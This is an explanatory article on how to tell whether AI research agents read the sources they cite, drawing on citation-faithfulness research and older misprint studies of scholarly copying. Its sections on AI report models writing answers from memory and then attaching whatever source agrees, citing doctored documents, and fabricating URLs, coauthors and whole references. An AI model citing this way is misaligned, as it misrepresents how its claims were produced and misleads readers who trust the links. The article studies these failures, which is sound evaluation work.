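# Detecting whether an AI agent actually read a source it cites

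## How a source reaches a citation, and what counts as consuming it

A research agent is a language model that calls tools, such as web search and page fetching, over several steps and then writes a report with citations. These citations are usually links beside individual sentences. Readers tend to treat such a link like a scholarly footnote, as a sign that the writer went to the source and found the statement there, but the link guarantees neither. The agent may have seen only two lines of the page in search results, read about the page on another website, or written the sentence from what it learned in training and looked for a link afterwards.

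Scholars also copy references from one another without looking them up, and bibliometricians, who study publication statistics, have used the misprints copied along with them to estimate how often this happens. AI agents are a more complicated case because software handles the text at several points between the page and the writer, and may shorten or reword it at each one.

### One run of an agent

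*DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, describes the basic design. A retrieval system finds documents likely to hold parts of the answer, software puts them into a prompt with the user's question, and the model writes an answer with links to the sources. The text available to the model as it writes is its context. Anything else it uses comes from parametric memory, which is what it learned in training.

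The agent first decides whether to search. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for the search function of its Claude models, Claude searches when a request depends on recent or changing information and answers directly when the request draws on established facts. So an agent with a search tool can still write from memory.

If the agent does search, the tool returns a list of links, typically with a title and a snippet (a short extract of the page). Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) examined the records of one OpenAI model, GPT Luna 5.6, in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They found that it worked almost entirely from snippets with a median length of 585 characters, or about a hundred words.

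The agent can then open a page and look for a passage within it, which OpenAI lists as two actions separate from search. Opening a page is optional, and five of the six systems that Singha Roy and colleagues could measure opened fewer than a third of the pages they cited.

Even when an agent opens a page, the full text may not reach its context. *Web fetch tool*, Anthropic's documentation for the function that opens pages, describes a setting that cuts off the text after a maximum number of tokens (words or fragments of words). Anthropic estimates that an average web page has about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF form about 125,000. With the 100,000-token limit in Anthropic's code example, the tool would cut roughly the last fifth of such a paper. Newer versions of the tool also let Claude write a program that filters the page and passes on only the parts that look relevant, and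 search results can be filtered the same way.

In some systems, a second model reads the sources. QUEST, an open research agent in the study by Singha Roy and colleagues, states a goal for each page it visits. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, reads the page in light of that goal and returns selected evidence and a short summary. The record shows a visit even though the model that writes the report never saw the page.

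In larger systems, a source passes through more agents before it is cited. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare these systems to a game of telephone: searchers compress the retrieved pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. The team sampled outputs at each stage and checked them against what that stage had received. In AI-Q, a system from the chipmaker Nvidia, extracts from a single document had lost necessary context in 3.8% of cases. In summaries that merged all the documents found for a query, 62% of sentences had errors of content or citation. In one chain the team traced, a searcher made up a claim, and the researcher and the orchestrator passed it along faithfully.

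Systems differ in how they add citations to the text. Google says its Gemini models handle the whole process, from searching to writing an answer with inline citations. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* describes a separate citation step. Subagents search, a lead agent combines their findings, and after the research ends, a "CitationAgent" goes through the documents and the report to find places for citations. Either way, the reader sees only a selection of the sources. OpenAI gives developers a separate list of every URL the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations.

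### The routes to a cited statement

A run like this leaves at least five ways for a cited statement to come about.

- Full document: the whole text of the source entered the context before the model wrote the statement.
- Part of the document: the agent opened the source, but a length limit, a filter or a search within the page let through only some of it.
- Snippet or title: the agent saw the source only as an entry in a list of results.
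- Another source's account: the agent read a news story, a review or a later paper that describes the source, and cited the original. A summary by another model in the same system is also an account of this kind, even though some component did open the page.
- Parametric memory: nothing from the source entered the context in this run. The model may have met the source, or something about it, in training.

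These can occur together. A single sentence can take its number from a snippet and its explanation from memory, and QUEST's extracts combine quotation with someone else's account.

The route matters because qualifications tend to appear in the body of a document, which a snippet leaves out. Singha Roy and colleagues tested this by giving Luna the full text of the documents it had cited and having it write its reports again. In the original reports, 29% of the main claims left out an important condition or distorted the evidence more seriously. Providing the full documents alone reduced that to 23%, instructing Luna to keep its conclusions within the evidence alone reduced it to 26%, and doing both reduced it to 12%. Access to the full text therefore helped mainly when the prompt also included that instruction.

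### Four questions about one citation

A citation raises four questions that are easy to confuse: whether the source exists, whether the agent opened it, whether it supports the statement it is cited for, and whether it influenced that statement. Answering yes to one settles little about the others.

Whether a source exists is the easiest thing to check, and citations still fail that check fairly often. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), 10.7% of the web addresses from two deep research agents were made up. A real source can also be the wrong one. *MagTrace* (2026) tests AI systems that look up the magnetic order of materials in the physics literature. For a model with no access to search, 122 citations were to real papers with an abstract, and in 21 of them the abstract contradicted the claim, which a check for existence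 alone would have missed. With a single search, the figure was 65 of 1,274.

The agent's record of tool calls, if the developer makes it available, shows whether the agent opened the source. "Opened" means only that the record shows a retrieval of the page in some form, regardless of how much of the text reached the model or whether the model used it.

Most evaluations of citations check whether the source supports the statement it is cited for. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues split each answer into statements and built a table with a row for each statement and a column for each source. A judge model then marked the cells where the source supported the statement. By this measure, between 40% and 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the system. The researchers downloaded the page text for this check themselves, so a mark means that the page supports the statement, even if the supporting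 paragraph was far below anything the agent had seen.

That leaves influence, which *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes as a critical and unverified assumption behind citations in AI answers. A model can write a sentence from memory and add a citation that is accurate but played no part in producing it.

### Correct citations and faithful ones

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, turned this gap into a definition. (RAG is retrieval-augmented generation, the general name for systems that fetch documents and give them to a model before it answers.) A citation is correct if the source supports the statement. It is faithful if it meets three conditions:

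1. the source is among the documents that the model retrieved as context;
2. the source supports the statement;
3. the source had a causal effect on the statement.

Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The model has two documents, one saying that Berlin is the capital of Germany and the other that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model answers "Berlin". If it took the answer from the first document and cites that document, the citation is faithful. If it already knew the answer and cites the first document after looking for one that agreed, the citation is correct but unfaithful. If it already knew the answer and cites the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" occurs there, the citation is both incorrect and unfaithful.

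The last two cases are post-rationalisation, which Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe as writing the answer first and then citing whatever passage looks close enough. Wallat and colleagues think the behaviour is common. They got one model to cite a doctored document in up to 57% of cases by copying a few words into it.

The first two cases produce the same text, including the link. If the first document had said "Bonn", a model that relied on it would probably have answered "Bonn", or at least reached its answer some other way, while a model that was only looking for agreement would still have said "Berlin". Rereading the finished answer can't reveal this difference, because faithfulness depends on how the model produced the text.

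The causal condition is hard to apply when the model already knows what the document says. If the model knows that the capital is Berlin and also reads it in the document, removing the document won't change the answer, even though the model may well have used it. Wallat and colleagues allow for this by requiring that, if the relevant information in the document changes, the model either gives a different statement or reaches its statement by a different process, such as falling back on memory. An outside observer can see a different statement, but detecting a different process behind the same words requires examining the model's internals. This difficulty mostly goes away for facts the model could not have known from training, which makes those facts especially useful to testers.

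The definition also doesn't specify how much of a source the model has to see. In their experiment, the "documents" were 100-token passages. An agent that reads a snippet, takes a figure from it and cites the page meets all three conditions without opening the page. It seems reasonable to say that an agent consumed a source if text from the source entered its context and affected what it wrote, but that is a matter of degree. A faithful citation establishes that an agent used a source, but not that it read the source.

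### Citations added after the writing

Wallat and colleagues describe two designs in which the system always chooses citations after the model has answered. In generate-then-retrieve, the model answers from memory, and the system then searches for documents that support the answer. In retrieve-then-generate, the model sees retrieved documents before it answers, but the system then runs a separate search for sources to cite, regardless of which documents the model used earlier. They call both unfaithful by design because nothing in the procedure links the choice of citations to how the model produced the answer.

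For generate-then-retrieve, this follows from the definition, because the source was not in the context when the model wrote. Retrieve-then-generate is less clear-cut, because the later search may happen to return the document the model had relied on, in which case all three conditions hold by luck. Anthropic's CitationAgent also works on a finished report, but it picks from documents the system had gathered for that report, which makes such a match more likely but does not ensure it. Alternatively, the model can write its citations along with the answer. These citations may be faithful, but Wallat and colleagues note that this is not guaranteed.

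### The likelihood ratio

Since the same words can come by several routes, a test has to find something that would turn out differently depending on the route. A feature of the output that is likely by one route and unlikely by another is a fingerprint. The likelihood ratio measures how good a fingerprint it is:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if route A) ÷ P(observation, if route B)

Here P is probability. An observation with a ratio of 1 does not help distinguish the two routes. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the more the observation helps.

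Suppose a friend says he has read a novel, and you suspect he only saw the film. If he names the heroine, you learn almost nothing, because nearly everyone who read the book or saw the film could do that. The likelihood ratio is close to 1. Then he mentions the heroine's aunt, whom the film leaves out. Suppose 30 in 100 readers would bring her up, but only 1 in 100 people who just saw the film would, having heard of her elsewhere. The ratio is now 30, so if you had thought the film three times as likely as the book, you should now think the book ten times as likely as the film.

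If he had not mentioned the aunt, that would have counted against him only slightly, since 70 in 100 readers would not have mentioned her either. Likewise, an agent's failure to mention a detail from deep inside a document is usually weak evidence that the text did not reach the model, even though mentioning one can be strong evidence that it did.

A model will give a well-known answer such as "Berlin" with or without the document, so a correct citation for it is almost no evidence of how the model got the answer. Testers therefore look for rarer details, such as a misprint that occurs in only one version of a reference, or create them by planting an invented fact in a page or changing an existing one.

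A ratio compares two particular routes. Knowing about the aunt distinguishes people who read the novel from people who saw the film, but a friend who had read a detailed plot summary would know about her too. Similarly, a planted fact can rule out memory as the agent's source without showing whether the agent read the whole page, the one paragraph containing the fact, or another model's summary of that paragraph.

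## Copied misprints in scholarly references

Misprints in reference lists can reveal copying without anyone having to plant a marker. An author who copies a reference from another paper's list also copies any misprint in it, whereas one who takes the reference from the cited paper itself will usually get the volume and page right or make a new mistake. In *Read before you cite!* (late 2002), Simkin and Roychowdhury, electrical engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, used only a citation database to estimate from copied misprints how many of the scientists who cite a paper have read it.

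Misprints are rare, so the method only works for papers with very many citations. The main example was a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, which begins on page 1181 of volume 6 of the *Journal of Physics C*. It had about 4,300 citations in the database of the Institute for Scientific Information (ISI), and 196 of them contained a misprint. Those 196 contained only 45 different misprints, and the most common one, a wrong page number, appeared 78 times.

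### From repeated misprints to an estimate

Simkin and Roychowdhury first had to rule out coincidence. A four-digit page number has 10,000 possible values, so they put the probability of accidentally repeating someone else's misprint at one in 10,000. That figure assumes every wrong number is equally likely, which understates the chance of coincidence. If only one of the four digits is wrong, there are 4 × 9 = 36 possible results.

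*Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, a later paper by Simkin and Roychowdhury, counts a little over fifty likely misprints for a typical reference, such as a wrong digit, a missing digit or two swapped digits. Even a misprint with a probability of one in fifty should turn up by chance only about 4 times among 196, far fewer than the 78 observed. To turn up 78 times by chance, it would need a probability of about 0.4.

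The first estimate follows from simple counting. Let T be the total number of misprints and D the number of distinct ones. Then T − D = 151 of the misprints repeat an earlier one, and the authors who made them must have copied. Nothing shows that the other 45 authors copied, so Simkin and Roychowdhury presumed them innocent. If R is the share of citing authors who went to the original, then

R ≈ D / T = 45 / 196 ≈ 0.23

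An obvious objection is that the 45 may not have read the paper either. Someone can copy a correct reference from another list and mistype it. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *An introduction to the theory of citing*, accept this and reach the same formula by another argument. Someone who copies a reference does not know whether it contains a misprint, so authors should copy wrong references as often as correct ones. Misprints therefore show how often authors copy references in general. On average, each new misprint spread to

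n = (T − D) / D = 151 / 45 ≈ 3.4

further references, including copies of copies. If authors copy every reference that often, then for each reference taken from the original there are 3.4 copied ones, and

R = 1 / (1 + n) = D / T

Suppose a paper has 1,000 citations, 250 from authors who looked up the original and 750 from authors who copied, so there are three copies for every lookup. Suppose also that ten authors each make a different slip, and that three others copy each one. The database will then contain 40 misprints, 10 of them distinct, and 10/40 gives the correct share of authors who looked up the original, one in four. It makes no difference whether any of the ten had seen the paper, because the calculation depends only on how many times each slip was copied.

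A small correction remains, because people also make slips while copying, and the copy then counts as a new misprint. If N is the number of citations and authors make a new misprint with probability M = D/N, the formula becomes

R = (D / T) × (N − T) / (N − D)

This lowers the answer in the example from 0.25 to 0.24, and the answer for the Kosterlitz–Thouless paper from 0.23 to 0.22.

### The copying model

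Simkin and Roychowdhury also derived the result from a model of how references spread. Each new author finds the reference in a randomly chosen paper that already cites the original. The author takes the details from the original with probability R and copies them from that paper with probability 1 − R. Either way, the author makes a new misprint with probability M.

The total number of misprints can then grow in two ways. An author can make a new one, or can accurately copy a reference that is already wrong, which is more likely the larger the share of wrong references, T/N. The growth in misprints with each new citation is therefore

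dT/dN = M + (1 − R)(1 − M) × T/N

As citations accumulate, the share of wrong references settles at

T/N = M / (R + M − RM)

If everyone consulted the original, R would be 1 and the share of wrong references would be M. With M at 1% and R at 0.2, the share is 4.8%, because copying multiplies each mistake almost fivefold. In the data, 4.6% of references were wrong. Substituting D = NM into this equation gives the corrected formula again, and therefore R = 0.22.

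The equation assumes that the share has had time to settle. It starts at zero, because the first citation is presumably correct, and it rises slowly. Allowing for this gives

T/N = (M / x) × (1 − 1/N^x), where x = R + M − RM

Simkin and Roychowdhury solved this numerically for R and got 0.17. Their main estimate of about 20% lies between that result and the first estimate. The adjustment matters most when comparing papers. If few authors consult the original, T/D grows roughly with the logarithm of N. The simple ratio would then make a famous paper look less read than an obscure one merely because authors had more time to copy its misprints.

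The model also predicts how unevenly misprints should repeat. A misprint that has appeared fifty times offers fifty places to copy it from, so common misprints pull further ahead of rare ones. The number of misprints that appear K times should fall off as

N_K ~ 1 / K^γ, where γ = 1 + 1 / ((1 − R)(1 − M))

This is a Zipf-like distribution, similar to the one the linguist George Zipf found in word frequencies. With R at 0.2 and M at 1%, γ is about 2.3, and the data gave a value close to 2. The similar shape supports the idea of copying, but the exponent is a poor measure of R because it barely changes when R is small. Any γ below 2 would even imply a negative share of readers, and the curve that Simkin and Roychowdhury fitted to the Kosterlitz–Thouless misprints corresponds to about 1.95. They therefore relied on the totals.

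### Twelve papers, and a change of wording

*Stochastic modeling of citation slips* extended the analysis to twelve well-known physics papers with between 397 and 4,301 citations. For each paper, Simkin and Roychowdhury also ran the model a million times with values of R from 0 to 0.9 and recorded how often each value produced the observed number of misprints. These five papers show the range of results:

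| Paper | Citations | Misprints | Distinct | D/T | R from simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (1974) | 2,578 | 263 | 32 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Kosterlitz and Thouless (1973) | 4,301 | 196 | 45 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Bak and Tang (1989) | 397 | 61 | 18 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987) | 1,717 | 33 | 14 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Feigenbaum (1978) | 1,639 | 36 | 21 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

If R is the same for all twelve papers, its median estimate is 18%, and it is below 34% with 95% probability. The individual estimates differ a lot, but they are statistically consistent with a single value of 20%. A test on only twelve papers could easily miss real differences. Wilson's 1974 paper fits least well, because citations of it contain more misprints than the model predicts even if nobody had consulted the original. However, about 5% of simulations with R at 20% produced at least as many.

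Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded from these results that authors copy about 70–90% of scientific citations from other papers' reference lists. In the abstract of their first paper, they had instead claimed that only about 20% of citers had read the original. After the public debate that followed, they conceded that nobody could rigorously prove that a copier had not read the paper, but they continued to call copiers "non-readers".

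Even the first paper defined reading loosely. In a footnote, it counts as a "reader" anyone who consulted a trusted source for the reference, which could be the paper itself or a widely used database, so a "reader" might never have seen the paper. The news coverage mostly left out this distinction. *Paper trail reveals references to unread by citing authors* (Ball, 2002), in *Nature*, reported that 22–23% of citations came from reading the original. *Scientists exposed as sloppy reporters* (Muir, 2002), in *New Scientist*, said that most scientists "do not bother to read the original".

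The 20% also applies only to authors who found the paper through someone else's reference list. Others find it directly, and they make up a larger share of citing authors when the paper has few citations. *Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011) calculates from the model that about four of the first ten authors to cite a paper consulted it. Across the journal *Physical Review D*, the share averages about a third.

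### Identical misprints without copying

The method treats every repeated misprint as a copy, but some misprints recur because they are easy to make. Christian Specht's *Mutations of citations* reports more than 600 variants of the reference to a 1970 *Nature* paper by Ulrich Laemmli, one of the most cited papers in the world. Many were ordinary typing or reading mistakes, such as swapping digits (page 608 for 680) or confusing digits of similar shape (630 for 680). Page numbers were off by one more than ten times as often as years, perhaps because the year means something to the person typing it.

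In a follow-up letter, *Citation mutation, revisited*, Specht (2010) separated copied misprints from independent ones by looking at where they occurred. The wrong page number 777 appeared in a few articles on closely related topics that also cited one another, which suggests copying. Another wrong page number, 681, appeared in unrelated fields, as one would expect of a typing error. Simkin and Roychowdhury's formula would count the repeats of both as copies.

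Databases can also create misprints. Stegmann (2002), in a mailing-list reply also titled *Read before you cite!*, identified the misprint that occurred 78 times as page 118, which is 1181 without its last digit. He was able to check five of the articles that supposedly contained it. Two did, but the other three gave the correct page, so those three errors arose in the database. He concluded that some of the equations probably needed to change.

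Simkin and Roychowdhury later checked 88 supposed misprints against the original articles and found that 16 (18%) were essentially correct references. They called this noise "with which we can live". But a mistake that a database makes repeatedly looks exactly like copying, so it lowers the estimate of R instead of averaging out. In the worst case, all 78 occurrences of page 118 would be database errors. Removing them would leave 44 distinct misprints among 118 in total and raise the first estimate from 23% to 37%, which would still mean that most of the citations were copied.

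In the early 1990s, the database recorded fewer than five references a year that gave the wrong page, 685, for Laemmli's paper. By the time Specht wrote, it recorded about 600 a year. In 2008, these references outnumbered the correct ones. But when Specht looked at the listed articles, most did not contain the error.

Authors also copy references from their own earlier papers, and those who do may well have read the cited paper years before. In the Kosterlitz–Thouless data, 39 of the repeats came from papers that shared an author with an earlier paper containing the same misprint. Leaving them out raises the first estimate to 45/157, or 29%.

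In *Dissemination network of referencing errors*, Liang and Zhong (2023) looked for misprints that would be less likely to recur by chance. They studied references to a 1951 biochemistry paper by Lowry and colleagues, the most cited paper in the world, and focused on those that got both the volume and the page wrong. The volume should be 193 and the page 265. There are 27 ways to get one digit of a three-digit number wrong, so there are 27 × 27 = 729 ways to get one digit wrong in each number.

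Liang and Zhong then traced which papers with the same double error cited one another or shared authors. For the ten most common errors, they usually found at least one paper that cited another paper with the same error. They inferred that some authors had copied from papers they did not cite, and that others had copied from their own earlier work. In the most extreme case, thirteen papers published between 1999 and 2007 had the same double error and at least one author in common.

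Liang and Zhong's counts can be used to estimate how many authors had consulted the paper, although Liang and Zhong did not do this themselves. They found 665 double errors for Lowry's paper, 370 of them distinct, and 463 for Laemmli's, 225 of them distinct. The ratio D/T is therefore 0.56 for Lowry and 0.49 for Laemmli, well above the average of 0.27 for the twelve physics papers. Biochemists may copy less than physicists, or a reference with two mistakes may be easier to notice and correct. Chance repeats and database errors may also have made copying look more common in the physics data than it was.

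### Reading the paper and copying the reference

All of these corrections concern how many authors copied a reference, but even a perfect count would not show how many had failed to read the paper. *Sloppy Science*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, calls it a fallacy to infer one from the other. Its author had often read a paper on one day and looked up the bibliographic details elsewhere on another.

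Simkin and Roychowdhury had anticipated part of this. They argued that before the internet, copying a reference took about as much effort as writing it out from the original, so someone who had the paper had little reason to copy. They added that anyone who used a faulty reference to find the paper would probably discover the fault. Both points are reasonable, but neither covers someone who read a library copy months earlier and no longer has it, which is close to what the blogger describes. Simkin and Roychowdhury later replied that non-reading is the simplest explanation and that critics should support other explanations with data. Misprint counts cannot settle the matter, because a copied misprint looks the same whether or not the person who copied it had read the paper.

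A distinctive misprint is strong evidence that an author copied a reference, because it is far more likely to appear in a copied reference than in one taken from the paper itself. Its strength as evidence that the author didn't read the paper depends on how often readers also copy references. If nine in ten non-readers and five in ten readers copy, the misprint is only 1.8 times as likely if the author didn't read the paper as if they did. An AI agent can likewise open a paper and take the reference from another page.

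*How Many Cited Papers are Not Read by Citing Authors?* (2003), in the newsletter of the US Office of Research Integrity, mentions a physicist who had studied citation statistics and thought 20% might be too low an estimate of how many citers read the papers they cite. His own estimate was 50%, but the newsletter does not explain how he arrived at it.

In *Who reads and who cites?*, Šubelj, Žitnik and Bajec estimated copying from the structure of a large citation network rather than from misprints. They modelled authors who read a paper, cite it or some of its references, and then follow some of those references to further reading. They adjusted the model until it reproduced the network's structure. In the fitted model, authors copied about 85% of their references but still read one paper for every two they cited, because they cited only about 30% of what they read. Someone with 100 references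 would have read about 50 papers, cited 15 of them, and copied the other 85 references without reading those works. These figures are inferred from citation patterns, and nobody observed the authors reading.

Many scientists also cite papers they have only partly read. Mindwise's *Citing is Easy, Reading is Hard*, a University of Groningen blog post, cites work by Klitzing, Hoekstra and Strijbos in which more than three quarters of authors admitted to doing this.

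### Reference managers

Simkin and Roychowdhury collected their data in 2002 and 2003, and much of it came from a time when authors typed their references by hand. Many authors now use a reference manager, a program that imports bibliographic details from a publisher or database and inserts them into the manuscript. This has probably reduced the number of new misprints, which leaves fewer for the method to count. Specht found that the typing error 681 fell from about 20 cases a year in the 1990s to fewer than 10 a year in the following decade, and he suggested reference managers as a possible cause.

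Software simplifies the mathematics in one respect. Simkin and Roychowdhury considered a version of their model in which people who copy make no errors, as with cut and paste. New misprints then come only from authors who work from the original, and D/T is exactly right on average, without correction.

The larger problem is that a reference manager gives the same record to people who read a paper and people who didn't. If the record is wrong, hundreds of authors can make the same mistake without looking at one another's reference lists.

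*Incorrect Citation Association for Articles in Online-Only Springer Nature Journals* (Kriváchy, 2025) documents a fault in the citation data of one of the largest scientific publishers. Many online journals identify articles by number instead of by page. Springer Nature's data service leaves out the article number in most formats and lists every such article as starting on page 1. Citation databases that rely on the service then appear to treat a citation of article 999, for example, as a citation of article 1 in the same volume. In both *Scientific Reports* and *Nature Communications*, five of the ten most cited articles are numbered 1. Kriváchy thinks the fault has probably existed since about 2011.

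A related error on the publisher's website replaces the article number with the number of pages in the article's PDF. A misprint count would treat repeats of either error as copying between authors. Kriváchy's explanation involves no such copying and is consistent with authors having read the articles or not.

### Known errors and papers that never existed

Some investigators avoided part of this uncertainty by starting with a single error whose origin they knew. For example, E. O. Wilson's book *Sociobiology* gave the wrong title for one of the papers it cited. In a 1983 study that Simkin and Roychowdhury describe, Broadus found 148 later papers that cited both the book and that paper, and 34 of them (23%) repeated the wrong title.

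This figure and the much higher 70–90% measure different things. Broadus could recognise only the authors who had copied the wrong title. The other 114 may have consulted the paper or copied the correct title from another list. Simkin and Roychowdhury also suspect that some of the 34 took both references from a third paper without using *Sociobiology*.

A wrong title can be more distinctive than a wrong digit. According to the Mindwise post, a 2012 editorial on the crisis of confidence in psychology cited Robert Rosenthal's 1979 paper "The file drawer problem and tolerance for null results" as "An introduction to the file drawer problem", and 21 other papers then gave the same wrong title. It seems unlikely that 21 groups of authors invented it independently, but some of them may have read Rosenthal's paper and copied only the reference from the editorial.

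Nobody can have read a cited work that does not exist. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) investigated one such work, "The art of writing a scientific article", supposedly published in 2000 by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton. Elsevier had made up the reference to show authors how to format their own. By October 2017, 398 publications in the Web of Science database had cited it.

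Nobody can have read this article, because it was invented, but most authors who cited it probably did not copy the reference from other papers. Nearly 90% of the citations were in conference papers, most of them in a series published by Elsevier. Conference organisers gave authors a template that included the reference as an example, and some authors seem to have left it in. These mistakes affected less than 0.5% of the papers in the series.

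Forgetfulness does not explain every citation of the phantom reference. Harzing obtained 12 of the 20 most cited publications that supposedly cited it. Eight used it to support a statement on an unrelated subject, three listed it without mentioning it in the text, and one did not contain it. Her follow-up, *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019), counted more than 500 citations and found another eight articles that used the phantom as support. Harzing suspects that a fault in the publisher's typesetting or proofing software may have combined with the use of numbered references, which make a wrong source harder to spot. If she is right, some authors may never have meant to cite it.

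Other non-existent works do seem to spread from one reference list to another. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025) examined one with 43 citations in Google Scholar. Language models now invent references too, but some of the papers citing this one were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Tay thinks at least some of these early citations were human errors, although the papers came from such poor sources that their dates are uncertain.

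Google Scholar may help such references spread. When it finds a reference that matches no document in its index, it can create an entry from the reference alone, marked "[CITATION]", and count later citations towards it. An author who searches for the work then finds a title and a citation count, but no abstract and usually no link to a text.

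## Errors in references written by AI

The misprint method assumes that whoever wrote a reference copied it from the paper itself or from somebody else's list. A language model can also write a reference from memory, and may produce a plausible author, title and journal for a paper that never existed. Such a reference shows that the model didn't read the work it cites, because there was nothing to read. But Simkin and Roychowdhury relied most on inferring copying from repeated errors, and that inference is weaker for references written by models, because two models can make the same mistake independently.

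### Addresses that never existed

AI agents mostly cite URLs, which software can check in bulk. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch analysed two collections of cited URLs in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. The first comes from ten models and agents made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which answered 100 research questions. The paper reports 53,090 URLs in this collection, but its counts for the ten systems add up to only 23,269. The second has 168,021 URLs from three models that answered expert-written questions in 32 fields.

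The researchers' software requested each URL. If the request failed, they classed the URL as non-resolving, unless the site had only refused access, as many sites do to automated visitors. They then looked up each non-resolving URL in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. An archived copy from any date showed that the page had once existed and the link had since stopped working. If there was no copy, they counted the URL as fabricated.

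By this measure, the ten systems fabricated between 3% and 13% of their URLs. For the other three models, the paper gives only the share of URLs that did not resolve, which was 8.2% overall and ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology.

Deep research agents fabricated 10.7% of their URLs. The figure for search-augmented models, which handle a question in a single query with search, was 4.8%. But there were only two agents, and they differed a great deal:

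| System | URLs | Fabricated | Dead but archived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Eight search-augmented models | 7,839 | 4.8% | 2.0% |

Gemini's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' URLs, so the 10.7% mostly reflects that product. OpenAI's agent did better than the simpler models on average. Rao and colleagues suggest that it may cite only pages it visited, and that other agents may combine the addresses of several retrieved pages into a new one. They could not test either explanation without access to the systems' internals.

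An agent cannot have opened a page at a web address that never existed. But it can cite a valid address without opening the page, because it can find the address in search results, remember it from training, or guess it from the way the site names its pages.

Even the first inference can be wrong. The test counts a page as fabricated if the page existed but disappeared before the Wayback Machine archived it. And if agents do blend addresses, an agent may have read a real page and then got its address wrong. The agent would not have opened the fabricated URL, but the statement citing it could still come from something the agent had read.

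Dead links, which point to pages that once existed, are also ambiguous. Rao and colleagues treat them as a sign of retrieval, since a search index can contain pages that have gone offline. Dead links made up about 65% of the non-resolving links from OpenAI's agent, whereas four of OpenAI's search-augmented models had none. But a model can also reproduce the address of a dead page from its training data.

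Bad URLs may soon become too rare to help investigators much. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker and had them correct their own answers to 435 questions. The share of links that didn't work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and to below 1% for the other two models. The checker usually checks that a page exists without downloading its text, so an agent can confirm that a link works without receiving any of the page's content.

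### Real papers with the wrong details

A reference to a real paper can also contain errors that suggest where the reference came from. For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed a reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that the team could not find in any of four indexes. The rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, which declined to answer about half the time, to 98.4% for the small model Ministral 3B.

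Another 30.9% of responses named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it. In these, the journal and the year were each correct more than 95% of the time, but the author list was correct in only 52%. Typically, the model gave the right first author and then invented the coauthors.

This pattern could be a sign that a model wrote the reference from memory. A model with the paper's first page in its context could copy the names, while a model working from memory seems to fill in the ones it cannot recall. However, Topaz and colleagues did not test models with search, so it is unknown how much more common the pattern is when a model works from memory than when it has the paper in its context. The pattern would also be evidence only about the reference, since an agent might read an extract of the article without its list of authors, use the extract properly and still invent the coauthors.

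Many references that look invented are probably distorted references to real papers. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) collected 69,557 references from ten models and compared each one that failed his check with the closest real publication. Of these failed references, 58% probably referred to a real paper and narrowly missed the threshold for a match. Another 31% were corrupted versions of real titles, and only 6% resembled nothing in the databases.

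### When models make the same mistake

Simkin and Roychowdhury's figure of one in 10,000 for the same error recurring by chance holds only if authors make errors independently. Errors by models trained on much the same text are not independent. Two models that have learned only part of a title may complete it with the same wrong words.

On multiple-choice tests, different models often choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models often agreed when both were wrong, on questions where choosing randomly among the three wrong options would produce agreement one third of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. But these tests offer only a few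 wrong options, one of which the test writer may have made especially tempting, while a model writing a reference can go wrong in far more ways.

Models can also invent the same names independently. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models that recommend software packages and found 104 non-existent package names that all five had invented. It suggests that this happens because tutorials often call a package by an informal name, which several models then learn, and because models extend a naming convention to cases where it does not apply. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) similarly traces invented experts, with names such as Sarah Chen and Elena Vasquez, who recur across unrelated websites. An invented author who appears in two reference lists is therefore weak evidence of copying.

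Complete references seem to match much less often. Fifty of the passages that Topaz and colleagues used had originally been published with a fabricated reference. When the 26 models filled the same gaps, they generally invented different references. On a scale from 0 to 1, their titles had an average similarity of 0.34 to the published fabrications, and the identifiers overlapped in 0.1% of cases. This comparison is limited because nobody knows which models, if any, produced the published fabrications or what prompts their users wrote.

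Naser compared models directly. Of the titles that only one model produced, 16.5% matched a real publication, compared with 87.4% of those that two models produced. About one in eight of the titles that two models agreed on therefore had no match. This is not the chance that two models will invent the same title, because it leaves out the titles on which they disagreed. Naser also rechecked 75 of the unmatched titles with a web search and found that 8 were real.

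None of these studies measured how often two models, given the same question, invent the same reference. The nearest substitute is how often one model repeats itself. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, sent the same requests to 13 models many times and calculated

stability = 1 − (number of different titles / total number of titles)

Stability for invented titles ranged from 0.007 for Microsoft's Phi-4 to 0.226 for DeepSeek's model. For real titles, it ranged from 0.19 to 0.58, mainly because models repeatedly cited famous papers.

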